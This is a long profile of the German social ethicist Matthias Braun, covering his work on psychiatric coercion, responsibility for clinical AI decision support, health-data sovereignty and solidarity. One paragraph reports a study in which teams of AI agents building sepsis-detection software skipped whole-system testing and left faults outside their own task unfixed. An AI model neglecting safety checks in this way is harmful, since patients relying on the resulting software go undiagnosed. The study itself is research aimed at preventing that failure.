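# Matthias Braun: career and work of a social ethicist at Erlangen and Bonn

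## Who is Matthias Braun, and what led to the chair in Bonn?

Matthias Braun (born 1984) is a German Protestant theologian and ethicist who holds the chair of social ethics at the University of Bonn. Social ethics concerns how institutions and shared practices ought to be arranged, not only how individuals ought to act. In Germany it often belongs to theology faculties, and the Bonn chair is in the Faculty of Protestant Theology. Braun writes mostly about new technologies in medicine. He asks who is responsible for a decision that software helped a doctor make, who may control health data, and what changes when a computer simulation of a patient's body begins to guide the patient's care. Much of this work draws on the concepts of recognition and vulnerability from an earlier study of psychiatry. Recognition means that others treat a person as someone whose claims count. Vulnerability is the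 basic human condition of being open to others, who can therefore hurt or disregard us.

### From Bochum to Erlangen

Braun studied biology and Protestant theology at the Ruhr University Bochum, according to RelBib's library record *Braun, Matthias 1984-*, and worked there as a student assistant to the theologian Günter Thomas. After a research post at the University of Marburg, Braun moved to Peter Dabrock's Chair of Systematic Theology II (Ethics) at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). The earliest project listed under Braun's leadership in FAU's *Dr. Matthias Braun* began in August 2013 and dealt with the ethics of human induced pluripotent stem cells. Researchers make these cells by returning adult cells to a state from which they can grow into many tissues.

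MaxSynBio, a research network in synthetic biology, followed a year later. Synthetic biology is the attempt to design or build living systems from their parts. The Max Planck Society and the German research ministry jointly funded the network. According to MaxSynBio's *Members of the Dabrock Group*, Dabrock led its ethics project and Braun led the team. The work ran until July 2020, and its results include a 2020 article that Braun wrote with Sandra Fernau and Dabrock on the concepts of life used in synthetic biology. A separate project on gene editing, from 2016 to 2018, led to a volume that Braun edited with Hannah Schickl and Dabrock. In October 2017 Braun began his first project on health data, and data and AI then took up a growing share of his work.

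Braun's doctorate is also from FAU, where the theology department accepted the thesis, supervised by Dabrock, in the summer of 2016. Braun defended it on 15 July. The official biography, the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Braun*, gives the grade as summa cum laude, the highest, and lists research fellowships in Bergen in 2019 and Maastricht in 2021. Braun also spent time in Oxford. From 2021 Braun headed a junior research group in Erlangen, "Ethics and Governance of New Technologies", and left it in September 2022 to take up the Bonn chair on 1 October. Within weeks, Braun received a European Research Council grant for work on digital twins, the patient simulations mentioned above, as the University of Bonn reported in *Matthias Braun receives ERC Starting Grant* (2022).

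### Coercion and recognition

The thesis appeared as a book, *Zwang und Anerkennung* ("coercion and recognition"), in 2017. Its practical subject is coercion in psychiatry. Braun (2017) distinguishes coercive measures, which serve security, such as strapping a patient to a bed, from coercive treatment, which serves therapy, such as forced medication. When he wrote the thesis, German law allowed both only if the patient was confined, and confinement was common. Between 2004 and 2014, involuntary placements rose from 46,381 to 55,292 under German guardianship law and from 62,981 to 83,034 under the federal states' own laws. These figures are for confinements, so they indicate the amount of forced treatment only indirectly.

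The standard way to handle such cases in medical ethics is to weigh a few principles, chiefly respect for autonomy, avoidance of harm and care for the patient's good. On this approach, doctors may step in when a patient has lost autonomy and would otherwise come to harm. Braun thinks the principles give too little guidance here. A doctor who leaves a refusing patient alone may be respecting autonomy, but may equally be acting out of care. The principles also presuppose that self-determination and care are separate and each clear in itself. Braun sees them as entangled from the start, because people become able to determine their own lives through the care of others. That care can open a way to self-determination, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will manage to take it.

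To work this out, Braun turns to theories of recognition. He starts from Hegel's idea that self and other struggle over who counts as somebody. In Braun's reading, though, Hegel's self can become entangled but never really lost. The social philosopher Axel Honneth, who developed Hegel's idea further, finds recognition in love, law and solidarity. Braun accepts that individuals come to a relation with themselves only within such shared forms of life, but he objects that Honneth still gives the process a goal, in which a self that deals rightly with the disrespect it meets can in the end return to itself. Honneth promises too much if, as Braun argues, no self was ever whole.

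Braun's alternative borrows from Bernhard Waldenfels, a philosopher of bodily experience, for whom a self takes shape by answering claims from outside it. For Braun, merely hearing such a claim is already a first form of recognition, which he calls "founding" in his thesis. Unlike recognition in Hegel, it does not have to be won in a struggle, and Braun argues against Honneth that no statute can fully contain it. Rights, contracts and arguments between equals build on it. Following the philosopher Thomas Bedorf, Braun also cautions that we always recognise a person *as* someone in particular, and so always miss something about them.

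Vulnerability is basic to this model because the self begins in relation to others. If I can relate to myself only because others have responded to me, their failure to respond harms me more deeply than an insult would harm someone whose self was already formed. Everyone is vulnerable in this way, though mental illness makes the vulnerability visible and often acute.

In February 2017, Braun applied this idea to hospitals in evidence to the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, at a hearing on "benevolent coercion". Braun (2017), in *Beantwortung der Fragen für die Anhörung „Wohltätiger Zwang“ in der Psychiatrie*, argued that people who temporarily lose hold of themselves remain part of relations of recognition and of the promises they have given and received. If doctors find that a patient cannot decide, then the patient first of all needs more help than others in reaching a decision.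 Braun pointed out that the UN disability convention requires states to give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, but did not go as far as those who read it as declaring every patient capable of consent.

The written answers also cover evidence on how patients judge coercion afterwards. In a study of 2,326 people admitted to hospitals against their will in eleven European countries, 55 per cent thought after one month that the admission had been right, and 63 per cent thought so after three months. Women, people who had lived alone and people with schizophrenia were more likely to keep thinking it wrong. Doctors who use force for a patient's good therefore often don't get the patient's agreement later.

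Banning coercion has problems of its own. Court rulings left Germany without a legal basis for coercive treatment from 2012 until early 2013, and a study of seven psychiatric hospitals in Baden-Württemberg compared that period with the year before. Most patients stayed only moderately longer, but a smaller group of especially vulnerable patients stayed much longer, and staff used more coercive measures on them. When a university hospital in Basel converted two closed wards to open ones, coercion fell there but rose on the wards that stayed closed. Braun suggests that staff may fall back on other routines they know. This is plausible, but the figures cannot show whether staff acted from habit or need.

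Coercion therefore remains, for Braun, a "limited last resort", since in some situations nothing else will protect a person from themselves. But Braun distrusts the phrase "last resort" because it offers false comfort, suggesting that a reliable remedy is available if all else fails. In Braun's view, ethicists should ask first how psychiatry can avoid coercion, and only then when it may be used. Staff must have tried every voluntary measure beforehand, and patients must take an active part in decisions. Braun also wanted a debate on advance directives for psychiatric care. The theory is more useful for criticising institutions than for deciding individual cases. It doesn't specify when a psychiatrist should override a refusal, and Braun says there can be no ethical manual for that decision.

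### What a theologian adds

The thesis appeals to the Bible and Christian doctrine, while the evidence to the Ethics Council does not. It uses Dietrich Bonhoeffer's idea of "preparing the way", which concerns the tension between the ultimate (God's final word) and the penultimate (the worldly affairs that come before it). In Braun's version, people prepare the way when they make the voices of the especially vulnerable audible in practice. The thesis also includes a short reading of the story in Mark's gospel in which Jesus heals a possessed man.

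Braun follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who asks believers to bring such ideas into public debate by translating them into terms that a secular public can follow. Theologians who refuse to do this give up their influence on that debate. But Braun also holds that theological ethics should be "transpartikular", Dabrock's term for addressing everyone while leaving it recognisable that its ideas of a good life come from a particular tradition. Such an ethics can also help people imagine alternatives to the norms they live under.

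Braun returned to the subject in *Vulnerable Life* (2020), a short article on the relationship between theological and philosophical ethics. It was apparently one of several replies in the *American Journal of Bioethics* to *There's No Harm in Talking*, in which McCarthy, Homan and Rozier regretted that theological and secular bioethics had become isolated from each other and tried to show what Christian ideas of the human being can offer secular colleagues. In another reply, *The Devil in the Details*, Colgrove objected that the two sides share phrases such as "protecting vulnerable populations" but often pursue deeply conflicting goals. This objection applies directly to Braun's programme, which relies on the word "vulnerability". Braun's insistence that the Christian origin stay visible is a partial answer because it does not hide the difference, but it does not show that people who agree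 on the word will agree on a case.

Braun's theological training mainly gives the ethics of technology a way of looking at people. Much of that field starts from a single user who consents or refuses, whereas an ethicist with his training starts from people who depend on one another and asks whose claims go unheard once a hospital or a state introduces a new system. A secular philosopher could ask the same, and several of the thinkers Braun relies on are secular philosophers. Theology contributes concepts, including the gift and acting on another's behalf, and a long practice of thinking about creatures who did not bring themselves into being, but no premises that the reader has to believe.

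### The collaborators

Braun was the sole author of the thesis and, later, of the first papers on digital twins. Most of Braun's work on technology is co-written, and the same few names recur in the University of Bonn's *Publications*.

Dabrock, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, is the longest-standing of these partners. He and Braun wrote together on assisted suicide in 2015, then on stem-cell patents, synthetic biology, the ownership of health data and AI in the clinic. Patrik Hummel, later at Eindhoven, has been Braun's main partner in work on data sovereignty, ownership and donation, and on what solidarity requires when medicine relies on patients' records. In 2020 they published a comment in *Nature* on the ethics of contact-tracing apps.

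Braun thanks Hannah Bleher for comments in the preface to the thesis, and Bleher later moved from Erlangen to the Bonn group. Bleher and Braun wrote together on how responsibility spreads when doctors use AI, and on how ethicists try to put AI ethics into practice. Eva Maria Hille was first author of a review, written with Hummel and Braun, of what human control over medical AI means. Hille's dissertation, on bias and justice in AI for health care, won a research prize from the Görres Society, a German learned society. Braun's work with the philosopher Darian Meacham began with gene editing. In 2019 they published two short pieces on it, one on trust after the use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR on the human germline, the other on the part the United Nations could play in the debate. Five years later they wrote a critique of "human-centred" AI.

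### Bonn since 2022

The chair now covers social ethics and the ethics of emerging technologies. The group describes its aim in the University of Bonn's *Department of (Social) Ethics* as finding out how new technologies change institutions and forms of social life, and how to shape those changes responsibly. It combines empirical research with conceptual analysis. In spring 2026, the University of Bonn's *Team* listed fourteen researchers and research associates besides Braun, and nine student researchers. Braun also still leads the ethics part of EmpkinS, a research centre in Erlangen that develops sensors for observing body movement.

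In 2023 Braun won a Falling Walls award, an international science prize from Berlin, in the social sciences and humanities category. Braun has been a research associate at Oxford's Uehiro centre for practical ethics since 2024. The Bonn group and Oxford jointly run a series on women thinkers in ethics.

Other activities reach further outside the university. In the monthly podcast "Billig und gerecht", Braun and the legal scholar Susanne Gössl discuss a contentious social issue from the perspectives of ethics and law. The title plays on an old German phrase meaning "right and fair", whose word for "fair", *billig*, now usually means "cheap". On 17 April 2026 the chair and two partner organisations brought ninth-graders from six Cologne schools to a theatre for a day on democracy. There is also an online lunch series on ethics, AI and health, for which the University of Bonn's *Events and Outreach*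 announced Hummel as the guest on 1 July 2026.

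## Who does Braun think is responsible when AI helps doctors decide?

Braun and his co-authors do not assign responsibility to any one person. They argue that people must keep authority over medical decisions, and that it is unfair to blame doctors alone for software they cannot check. Developers, hospitals, patients and lawmakers therefore have to decide who is responsible for what, and decide again when the technology changes. Braun and his co-authors set out this position in two papers, a "Primer" from 2020 and "Diffused responsibility" from 2022. Both are about clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians a diagnosis, prediction or treatment recommendation for a particular patient.

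### A dilemma for doctors

Braun and Hummel were the Primer's main authors. Dabrock and Susanne Beck, from the criminal law institute at Leibniz University Hannover, commented on every part. The German health ministry funded one of the two projects behind the Primer, DABIGO, and the research ministry funded the other, vALID.

Braun, Hummel and colleagues explain in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, a blog post about the Primer, that they began with how AI software changes relations between people in the clinic. Expert groups usually begin by listing ethical principles for AI and then try to apply them. How relations change depends largely on the type of system. A conventional system takes patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative one gathers the data itself, shows the clinician the result and writes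 it into the patient's record. A fully automated system makes decisions without a clinician taking part.

As systems move along this range, clinicians share more of the decision with the machine, and its output can also shape what they expect to find. Clinicians and patients have more evidence to weigh together, which may contradict what they had already agreed. Patients also become connected to the machine, because their data help train it and its output then affects their care.

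The Primer traces how AI decision support affects trustworthiness, transparency, agency and responsibility, and argues that these can't be handled separately. A doctor who cannot see why a system recommends a drug cannot explain the recommendation to the patient. The patient is then less able to take part in the decision, has less reason to trust it, and will find it harder to say afterwards whose decision it was.

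Some writers argue that the doctor keeps final responsibility as long as the software only advises. The Primer argues that this becomes less plausible as systems grow more complex, because a doctor cannot check a calculation based on more data than any person could review. Either responsible clinicians give up useful tools because those tools are opaque, or society reconsiders who is responsible and liable.

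The Primer takes the second course and looks for guidance in "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, not machines, keep real authority over important decisions. It admits that the concept is fuzzy and offers three proposals to make it more specific. Lawmakers should develop new liability rules and ways of certifying algorithms and developers, for instance by tying approval to evidence that a system improves patients' outcomes. Patients should help manage their own data. Clinicians and patients should weigh any remaining risk together, even when the software has a good record. The Primer foresees that doctors who depart from a successful system's advice may have to justify themselves, and accepts this where there is sound evidence that the system serves patients better in that setting.

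The Primer lists legal options, including compulsory insurance and legal personhood for AI, without choosing among them. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) systematically reviewed the literature and found no robust account in health of the central concept, meaningful human control. They proposed dividing it into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. This broader view is useful because a doctor who can override a system in principle may still lack the training to do it well, or never learn whether the override was right, but it does not yet specify how much control is enough.

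### The tumor board

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, work through a single example, the "digital tumor board", a neural network for breast cancer that Yang and colleagues described in 2017. On an ordinary tumor board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The network learns from doctors' past treatment decisions, then scores radiation, surgery and systemic therapy (drugs that act on the whole body) for a new patient and lists similar earlier cases. A high score therefore means that doctors would probably have chosen the treatment, but it doesn't show that patients did well on it.

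Suppose the system recommends surgery over radiotherapy for a patient whose health makes surgery risky. The clinician follows the recommendation, and the patient suffers serious harm. In one version, the clinician disagreed but gave way because the system had always been right before.

The causal question is where the error arose. The training data may have been biased, the learning process may have gone wrong, or the clinician may have misused the output. Even the developers will struggle to retrace how the network reached its score. That difficulty matters because, in a tradition going back to Aristotle, people are responsible only for what they could control and knew enough about.

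Bleher and Braun doubt that it is morally fair to hold only the clinician accountable, especially one who would have decided differently without the software. Others who might now share responsibility include developers, vendors, the hospital and even the people whose records trained the system. Some philosophers ask whether the software is itself a moral agent, but Bleher and Braun think that giving it moral status would not tell us how to distribute responsibility. They also describe a harder case, in which the software runs as designed and everyone uses it correctly, but it gives worse recommendations for overweight patients or those with a rare genetic predisposition because of the historical records it was trained on.

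Even without AI, the law divides responsibility in hospitals among several parties. In Germany, the head physician is responsible for a department, the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can sue the treating doctor personally for malpractice. One operation may lead to several of these claims. AI adds the manufacturer to the parties who may be responsible, and it changes what patients expect of doctors and what doctors may delegate.

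### Why Bleher and Braun start from diffusion

When AI contributes to a patient's injury, Bleher and Braun start from the diffusion of responsibility, in which responsibility could be assigned to several agents and in several ways, and has not been settled. Many ethicists would instead see a responsibility gap, where no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. For Bleher and Braun, the patient at first faces too many candidates for responsibility, and a gap opens if nobody sorts them out. Each party may wait for the others to act, as in the "bystander effect" from social psychology, or the facts may become so obscure that the patient can't establish a claim. In this sense, gaps result from badly managed diffusion. If diffusion is managed well, it may even lead to a fairer arrangement than the old one.

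The first idea is vulnerability, familiar from Braun's thesis. People need others to take responsibility because they can be hurt and disregarded, so an inquiry should hear the injured patient's claims as well as look for a culprit. The second idea, "daring", comes from Bonhoeffer. Anyone who takes responsibility acts without certainty and accepts that the result may be bad, however carefully they assess the risks. Finally, responsibility must stay open to revision. Parents' responsibility changes as their children grow up, and an arrangement that suits software advising doctors may not suit software that talks to patients directly.

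These ideas explain why people should assign responsibility and review the assignment, but not who should be responsible. Hospitals and lawmakers can revise the arrangement only for future patients, because a patient who seeks compensation needs a rule that was fixed before the operation.

### Who would pay?

Bleher and Braun propose three remedies. The first is building in options for control, such as monitoring and consent that patients can adjust over time. Monitoring might have revealed that the tumor board gave poor advice for patients with this condition. Adjustable consent would have helped little, because it governs how the system uses a patient's data, not which treatment it recommends.

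Patients would also participate by helping to develop such systems, and could get advice and give feedback through an app. The patient in the example might then have asked in time why the system recommended surgery.

The last remedy is fault management, which includes clear standards of liability, a complaints service for patients and support for clinicians, with room to acknowledge harm and forgive mistakes. Bleher and Braun also ask how far people should have a right to make mistakes, including when they decline to use a system. On this basis, the parties could pool their risk and share liability and its costs according to the degree of risk in each case.

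Bleher and Braun concede that their argument cannot determine whom we should hold responsible, so an injured patient still does not know who must pay. Pooling comes closest to solving this, because a common fund could compensate the patient before anyone has traced the error. But someone would still have to decide who pays into the fund, and whether a developer who used poor data owes more than a hospital that failed to train its staff.

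In 2022 they reported that the law was still being debated, with proposals ranging from wider product liability to treating AI as an "e-person". The EU has since settled part of that debate with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which counts software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and courts may presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. In the tumor board case, a court would have to decide whether software that faithfully reproduces past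 decisions but misses this patient's risk is defective. National law still governs claims against the doctor or hospital.

### Is there a gap, and does explanation matter?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Bleher and Braun report his argument, we routinely assign responsibility in complicated cases, and we hold pet owners liable for damage they could neither control nor foresee. Bleher and Braun agree with Tigard that responsibility takes many forms, but still think that gaps can arise. The pet example supports their view more than his, because owners are liable under a rule made in advance, and someone has to write the corresponding rule for clinical AI.

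Blame is also only one form of responsibility, as Giubilini (2025) points out in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own is not to blame, yet he owes the family an explanation and an apology, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. By the same reasoning, the clinician owes the injured patient an explanation even if the clinician is not to blame. This answer is more definite than Bleher and Braun's, but it doesn't settle who should pay compensation, and Giubilini discusses only cases in which a human makes the final decision.

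Alex London, as Bleher and Braun describe his view, argues that doctors' own decisions mix experience, association and causal evidence, and are often no easier to explain than a machine's. Testing whether a system is accurate and reliable should therefore come before explaining it, and some explanations mislead. Bleher and Braun partly agree. Most patients take medicines without knowing the biochemistry, so the need for explanation depends on the setting. The point also weakens the Primer's dilemma, since a doctor can responsibly use an opaque tool if good trials support it.

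In the tumor board example, if accuracy means agreement with earlier doctors, the system could be highly accurate and still repeat their mistakes. London's argument therefore works only if trials test recommendations against what happened to patients. Even then, someone who has suffered harm cannot contest the decision without some explanation of it.

### What doctors and patients say

Doctors in one German study were willing to accept more responsibility than the Primer describes as fair. For *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), Samhammer, Roller and colleagues interviewed fourteen physicians, seven senior and seven junior, who had tested a tool for kidney transplant care. Hummel and Dabrock were co-authors, but Braun was not. The tool used data from about 1,500 patients to predict whether, within 90 days, the body would reject the kidney or the transplant would fail.

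In internal tests, the tool scored 0.83 for predicting rejection and 0.95 for predicting failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The physicians scored 0.64 and 0.81 without it and did no better with it (0.63 and 0.78). They still placed responsibility with the treating physician, and some suspected that refusing this responsibility would create the diffusion or gaps that ethicists describe. Several made their own assessment first, and one ignored predictions that seemed absurd. Unlike the clinician in the tumor board example, these physicians did not defer to the tool, but it was experimental and had no record of success. A study of fourteen people at one institution cannot show how doctors behave after years of using a system that is usually right.

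Patients in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* also saw such systems as instruments. One of them said that responsibility "remains with the one who is holding the knife". Opinions were less uniform in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a study with 20 patients and 11 healthcare professionals. Seventeen patients and seven professionals thought the cardiologist's role would stay the same. Four patients and five professionals expected general practitioners or junior doctors using the software to take over some of the cardiologist's work. If they are right, the person responsible for a decision may often have less expertise to check the software.

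### Diffusion in work since 2025

Bleher and Braun were writing when reviews still judged predictive models unfit for clinical use. Doctors now have far more capable tools, though evidence from their use in patient care has not kept up. Decision2Care, the system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), proposes medical orders from a fixed set of options and records the evidence and the probability for each, so that a clinician can approve, change or reject them. Such a record would help with the causal question in the tumor board case. The developers have so far tested the system only on past cases.

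Later writers mostly use the term "diffusion" without the optimism. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, treats diffusion as a source of ethical and legal ambiguity and holds that only human professionals can be truly accountable. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, cite Bleher and Braun and ask whether a decision procedure can avoid diffusion. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. They prove that when agents act in turn and know all earlier moves, a procedure avoids diffusion only if it always eventually leaves the whole choice to one agent.

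This result favours managing diffusion over abolishing it, because few people would want a hospital in which one party decides everything. But the definition works poorly for the tumor board and leaves out what the people involved knew. It makes the clinician responsible because they could have declined to operate, and the patient responsible because they could have refused consent. It does not make the developers responsible, because a doctor might have operated whatever the software recommended.

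*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) challenges the claim that gaps come from diffusion. It describes US states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. When both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so nobody is responsible if responsibility requires the power to prevent the outcome alone. This gap does not come from mismanaging a surplus of responsible agents, because there were none. Bleher and Braun could answer that they use "diffusion" more broadly, since people would dispute whether to blame the board or the governor. Still, the example suggests that some gaps result from how a procedure is designed, and that discussion among the parties will not close them.

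The way responsibility is shared can affect care, as an experiment by Liu and Wu (2026) shows. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, they gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. A control group got 59 per cent of the diagnoses right, and physicians who read that they bore full responsibility did about the same (60 per cent). Those who read that they shared it equally with the developers got 50 per cent. That drop could be chance, but their confidence was clearly a poorer match for their accuracy than the control group's. The group that received reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed did best, at 72 per cent. Liu and Wu did not measure whether anyone felt less responsible, so diffusion of responsibility is only a plausible explanation. Still, the result is a warning for any scheme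 of pooled liability, because doctors who hear that others share the blame may check less carefully.

The same problem can arise before a tool reaches the hospital. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a cost limit that made it impossible to catch nearly every case. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, software built by a team of nine agents caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and did not fix faults outside their own task. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification.

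Human institutions can assign duties in the same way. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) listed the duties assigned in a 2021 statement by the German Medical Association's ethics commission. The statement required physicians to check recommendations for plausibility, and hospitals to choose systems and train staff. It made nobody in particular responsible for maintaining and protecting the systems, or for auditing how they use data. Ziethmann and her colleagues suggest that manufacturers take on the maintenance. Such a list gives the parties in Bleher and Braun's scheme specific duties to negotiate over, and the tumor board patient could use it to see where to complain first.

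## What does Braun make of data sovereignty, trustworthy AI and human-centred AI?

Braun and his co-authors accept all three as aims, but they think European policy debates often treat them too simply. They argue that control over data must include ways to share data as well as withhold them, that no set of criteria can guarantee trust, and that AI policy centred on "the human" needs a broader idea of what humans are. Most of this work concerns health data, because clinical software is trained on patients' records.

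Suppose a hospital asks a patient to share her records with researchers building software to predict strokes. Her options depend on whether she owns the data, can only consent to their use, or has data sovereignty. Sovereignty would mean she can control how others access and use her data, and that social conditions make this control possible.

### Should patients own their data?

In 2020, Braun, Hummel and Dabrock asked what people want when they call for data ownership. Most legal scholars hold that nobody can own data. Property law suits things that one person can keep from others, whereas a hospital can copy a patient's file without taking anything away from her. EU data protection law gives her some powers that resemble an owner's, such as the rights to see her data, have them erased and move them elsewhere, but it also allows some processing without her consent.

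Even if data could be property, a patient's file might belong to the hospital. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, and the hospital's staff did most of the work of turning the patient's symptoms and blood samples into a record. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock reply that Locke's rule covers only things nobody already had a claim to. The record was new, but the patient already had a life and a claim to shape it herself. Locke also allowed people in need a claim on what others have to spare, and some privacy may count as a basic need. These replies weaken the hospital's claim to own the file, but they don't make the patient its owner.

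Hummel, Braun and Dabrock also identify four kinds of disagreement among people who call for data ownership. First, some want full property rights, while others want only a few of an owner's powers. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré counted eleven rights and duties in ownership, and a person can hold some without the rest, like the owner of a historic house who may not pull it down. Second, people disagree about selling data. The technologist Jaron Lanier wants companies to pay people whenever information about them proves valuable, but for the philosopher Luciano Floridi my data are "mine" in the way my body is, which counts against trading in them. Third, they disagree about whether ownership should mainly keep others out or help people take part in common projects, for instance by donating data. Finally, they disagree about whether the owner should be an individual or a community.

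If the patient owned her file outright, she could sell it to the stroke researchers. She would probably get little for it, because one record is worth hardly anything until someone combines it with thousands of others. She might also lose any say over how others use it later.

Hummel, Braun and Dabrock use a debate between Honneth and the philosopher Nancy Fraser to explain what the competing demands have in common. Fraser treats fair distribution and recognition as separate demands of justice, while Honneth, whom Braun criticised in his thesis, thinks recognition is more basic. The three don't take sides. They read calls for data ownership as demands both for a fairer share of the resources and power that data bring and for recognition as people with a say. A lawyer who replies that property in data does not exist therefore misses the point. The three don't decide whether people should own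 data, but they ask for effective means of controlling data.

Several critics object that such control would harm medical research, because patients could withhold the data that new treatments depend on. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock call the choice between control and research a false one, because how much patients share also depends on how easy sharing is, whether hospitals' systems can exchange data and whether patients trust the researchers. And if control did slow research, someone would still have to justify overriding patients' wishes. The second reply is stronger, since the first rests on a prediction about what patients would do.

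### From consent to sovereignty

Hummel, Braun and colleagues argued in *Sovereignty and Data Sharing* (2018) that privacy alone would not give the patient sovereignty, because she also needs ways of sharing data that she can control. Central to their account is dynamic consent, which she can adjust over time and which Bleher and Braun later recommended for clinical software. With a broad consent form, the patient signs once for medical research in general and may never learn which projects use her file. Dynamic consent could let her accept stroke researchers, refuse a drug company and withdraw later. "Data agents" acting for her could direct the data according to her preferences, so that she need not answer every request herself. But withdrawing would not remove what software had already learned from her file.

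For *Data sovereignty*, Hummel, Braun and colleagues (2021) reviewed 341 publications to find out what "sovereignty" means in debates about data. They counted how often terms such as data sovereignty, digital sovereignty and cyber sovereignty appeared, and recorded whose sovereignty each text discussed, in what context, and which values it invoked. The meanings varied widely and were sometimes unclear. The claimants ranged from individuals to countries, and what they claimed included meaningful control and ownership. The review arranges these meanings in a grid and connects the concept with inclusive deliberation and respect for fundamental rights.

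Such a broad concept can support opposite conclusions about the same medical records. A patient could invoke sovereignty to send her records to researchers abroad, and her government could invoke it to keep them in the country. The grid would help the two sides see that they are making different claims, but we cannot decide whose claim should prevail by surveying how people use a word.

In *Is digital sovereignty normatively desirable?*, Braun and Hummel (2024) answer the title's question with a conditional yes. They distinguish sovereignty as absolute power, as embodied power and as institutional power, and argue that the European debate consistently overlooks two of these aspects, which concern how a sovereign relates to the people who are supposed to accept its claim to sovereignty. They conclude that digital sovereignty could be part of a good framework for governing technology if it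 takes in all three aspects, is oriented towards vulnerability and freedom, and treats tensions as starting points for new rules.

The relation matters because the patient may have an absolute right to refuse on paper, but she depends on the hospital for treatment and may hesitate to disappoint her doctor. A separate office that handles research requests and never tells her doctor what she decided would do more for her freedom than a stronger right to refuse.

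*Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, also from 2024, instead defines sovereignty as authority, meaning legitimate control, so anyone who merely has power over data must show by what right they hold it. This gives critics a clearer question to put to a ministry or a company than Braun and Hummel's openness to tensions does. But a definition based on legitimacy still needs standards for what is legitimate, and vulnerability and freedom could supply some of them. The debate could use such standards. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) observes that politicians of all parties want digital sovereignty and could justify almost any digital policy with it.

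### Solidarity and its gaps

The patient might share her records simply to help others. Hummel and Braun examined this motive in 2020 by distinguishing what makes a life go well (the good) from what justice requires (the right). Sharing data usually serves the good, since it improves research and can be an act of solidarity, in which people accept burdens to help others they see something in common with. In several interview and survey studies, people who gave genetic data to research said they hoped to help future patients.

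But generous acts can lead to unjust results. Software that learns to recognise skin cancer mainly from pictures of fair-skinned people may miss it on darker skin. Predictions can also create a class of people who are healthy but know they are likely to fall ill, and insurers may treat them unequally. When Hummel and Braun wrote, German health insurance covered preventive drugs for carriers of Factor V Leiden, a gene variant that makes blood clots more likely. They reported that it provided nothing comparable for carriers of BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer.

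Tracking can put pressure on people who would rather not take part. An employer's wellness programme may reward staff who share their fitness data and so penalise those who don't. Contact-tracing apps, which alerted users during the pandemic if they had been near an infected person, raised the same problem because they worked only if enough people installed them. Braun and Hummel discussed this in a 2020 letter to *Nature*, listed by the University of Bonn as *Contact-tracing apps: contested answers to ethical questions*. In a longer piece that year, they neither endorsed nor rejected such apps in general. They held that whether it is unfair to expect people to use one depends on the app, the epidemiology, the values at stake and what a society has negotiated. But they warned that the burden of proof can shift to those who decline.

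They propose that people should control the flow of their data, including knowing what others can infer from it. They also want regulators to look at outputs, meaning what the software does to people's lives, as well as at how developers obtain the data. The patient's consent covers only the input. A rule about outputs would protect her if the stroke software later led to worse treatment, and would equally protect a neighbour who had refused to share any data.

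The two parts can conflict. If many members of one minority distrust the hospital and withdraw their data, the software will probably work worse for that minority. Hummel and Braun require fair consideration of data from all populations, but this requirement does not explain how developers should achieve it when people have good reasons to withhold their data.

Braun (2025) returned to solidarity in a short single-author commentary, *How predictive medicine leads to solidarity gaps in health*. It discusses "P4 medicine", which is meant to be personalised, preventive, participatory and predictive. If the stroke software were finished, it might give our patient a 70 per cent chance of a stroke within two weeks, even though she feels perfectly well. Braun argues that public health systems rest on a shared uncertainty: nobody knows whether, when or how badly they will need care, so everybody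 has a reason to pay in. Accurate predictions reduce that uncertainty.

The first "solidarity gap" arises when access to care is no longer tied to having symptoms. Most health systems pay for care only once a doctor has confirmed that someone is ill, with exceptions such as high blood pressure. People recognise pain as a sign that something is wrong and that others should help, but a probability of illness is not such a sign. The patient therefore has to work out what it means for her, and society has to decide whether it entitles her to treatment. This is why Braun wants governance to include the ability to narrate and interpret predictions, which laws and technical standards don't provide.

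The second gap concerns what health systems do with a prediction. If an insurer learns that the patient ignored software's advice to change her habits, her stroke may begin to look like her own fault. Responsibility for health then shifts to the individual. Braun objects that this shift ignores what we know about structural injustice and discrimination, and denies that human life is vulnerable. It would also undermine the reasons for supporting people with disabilities or those who enjoy dangerous sports.

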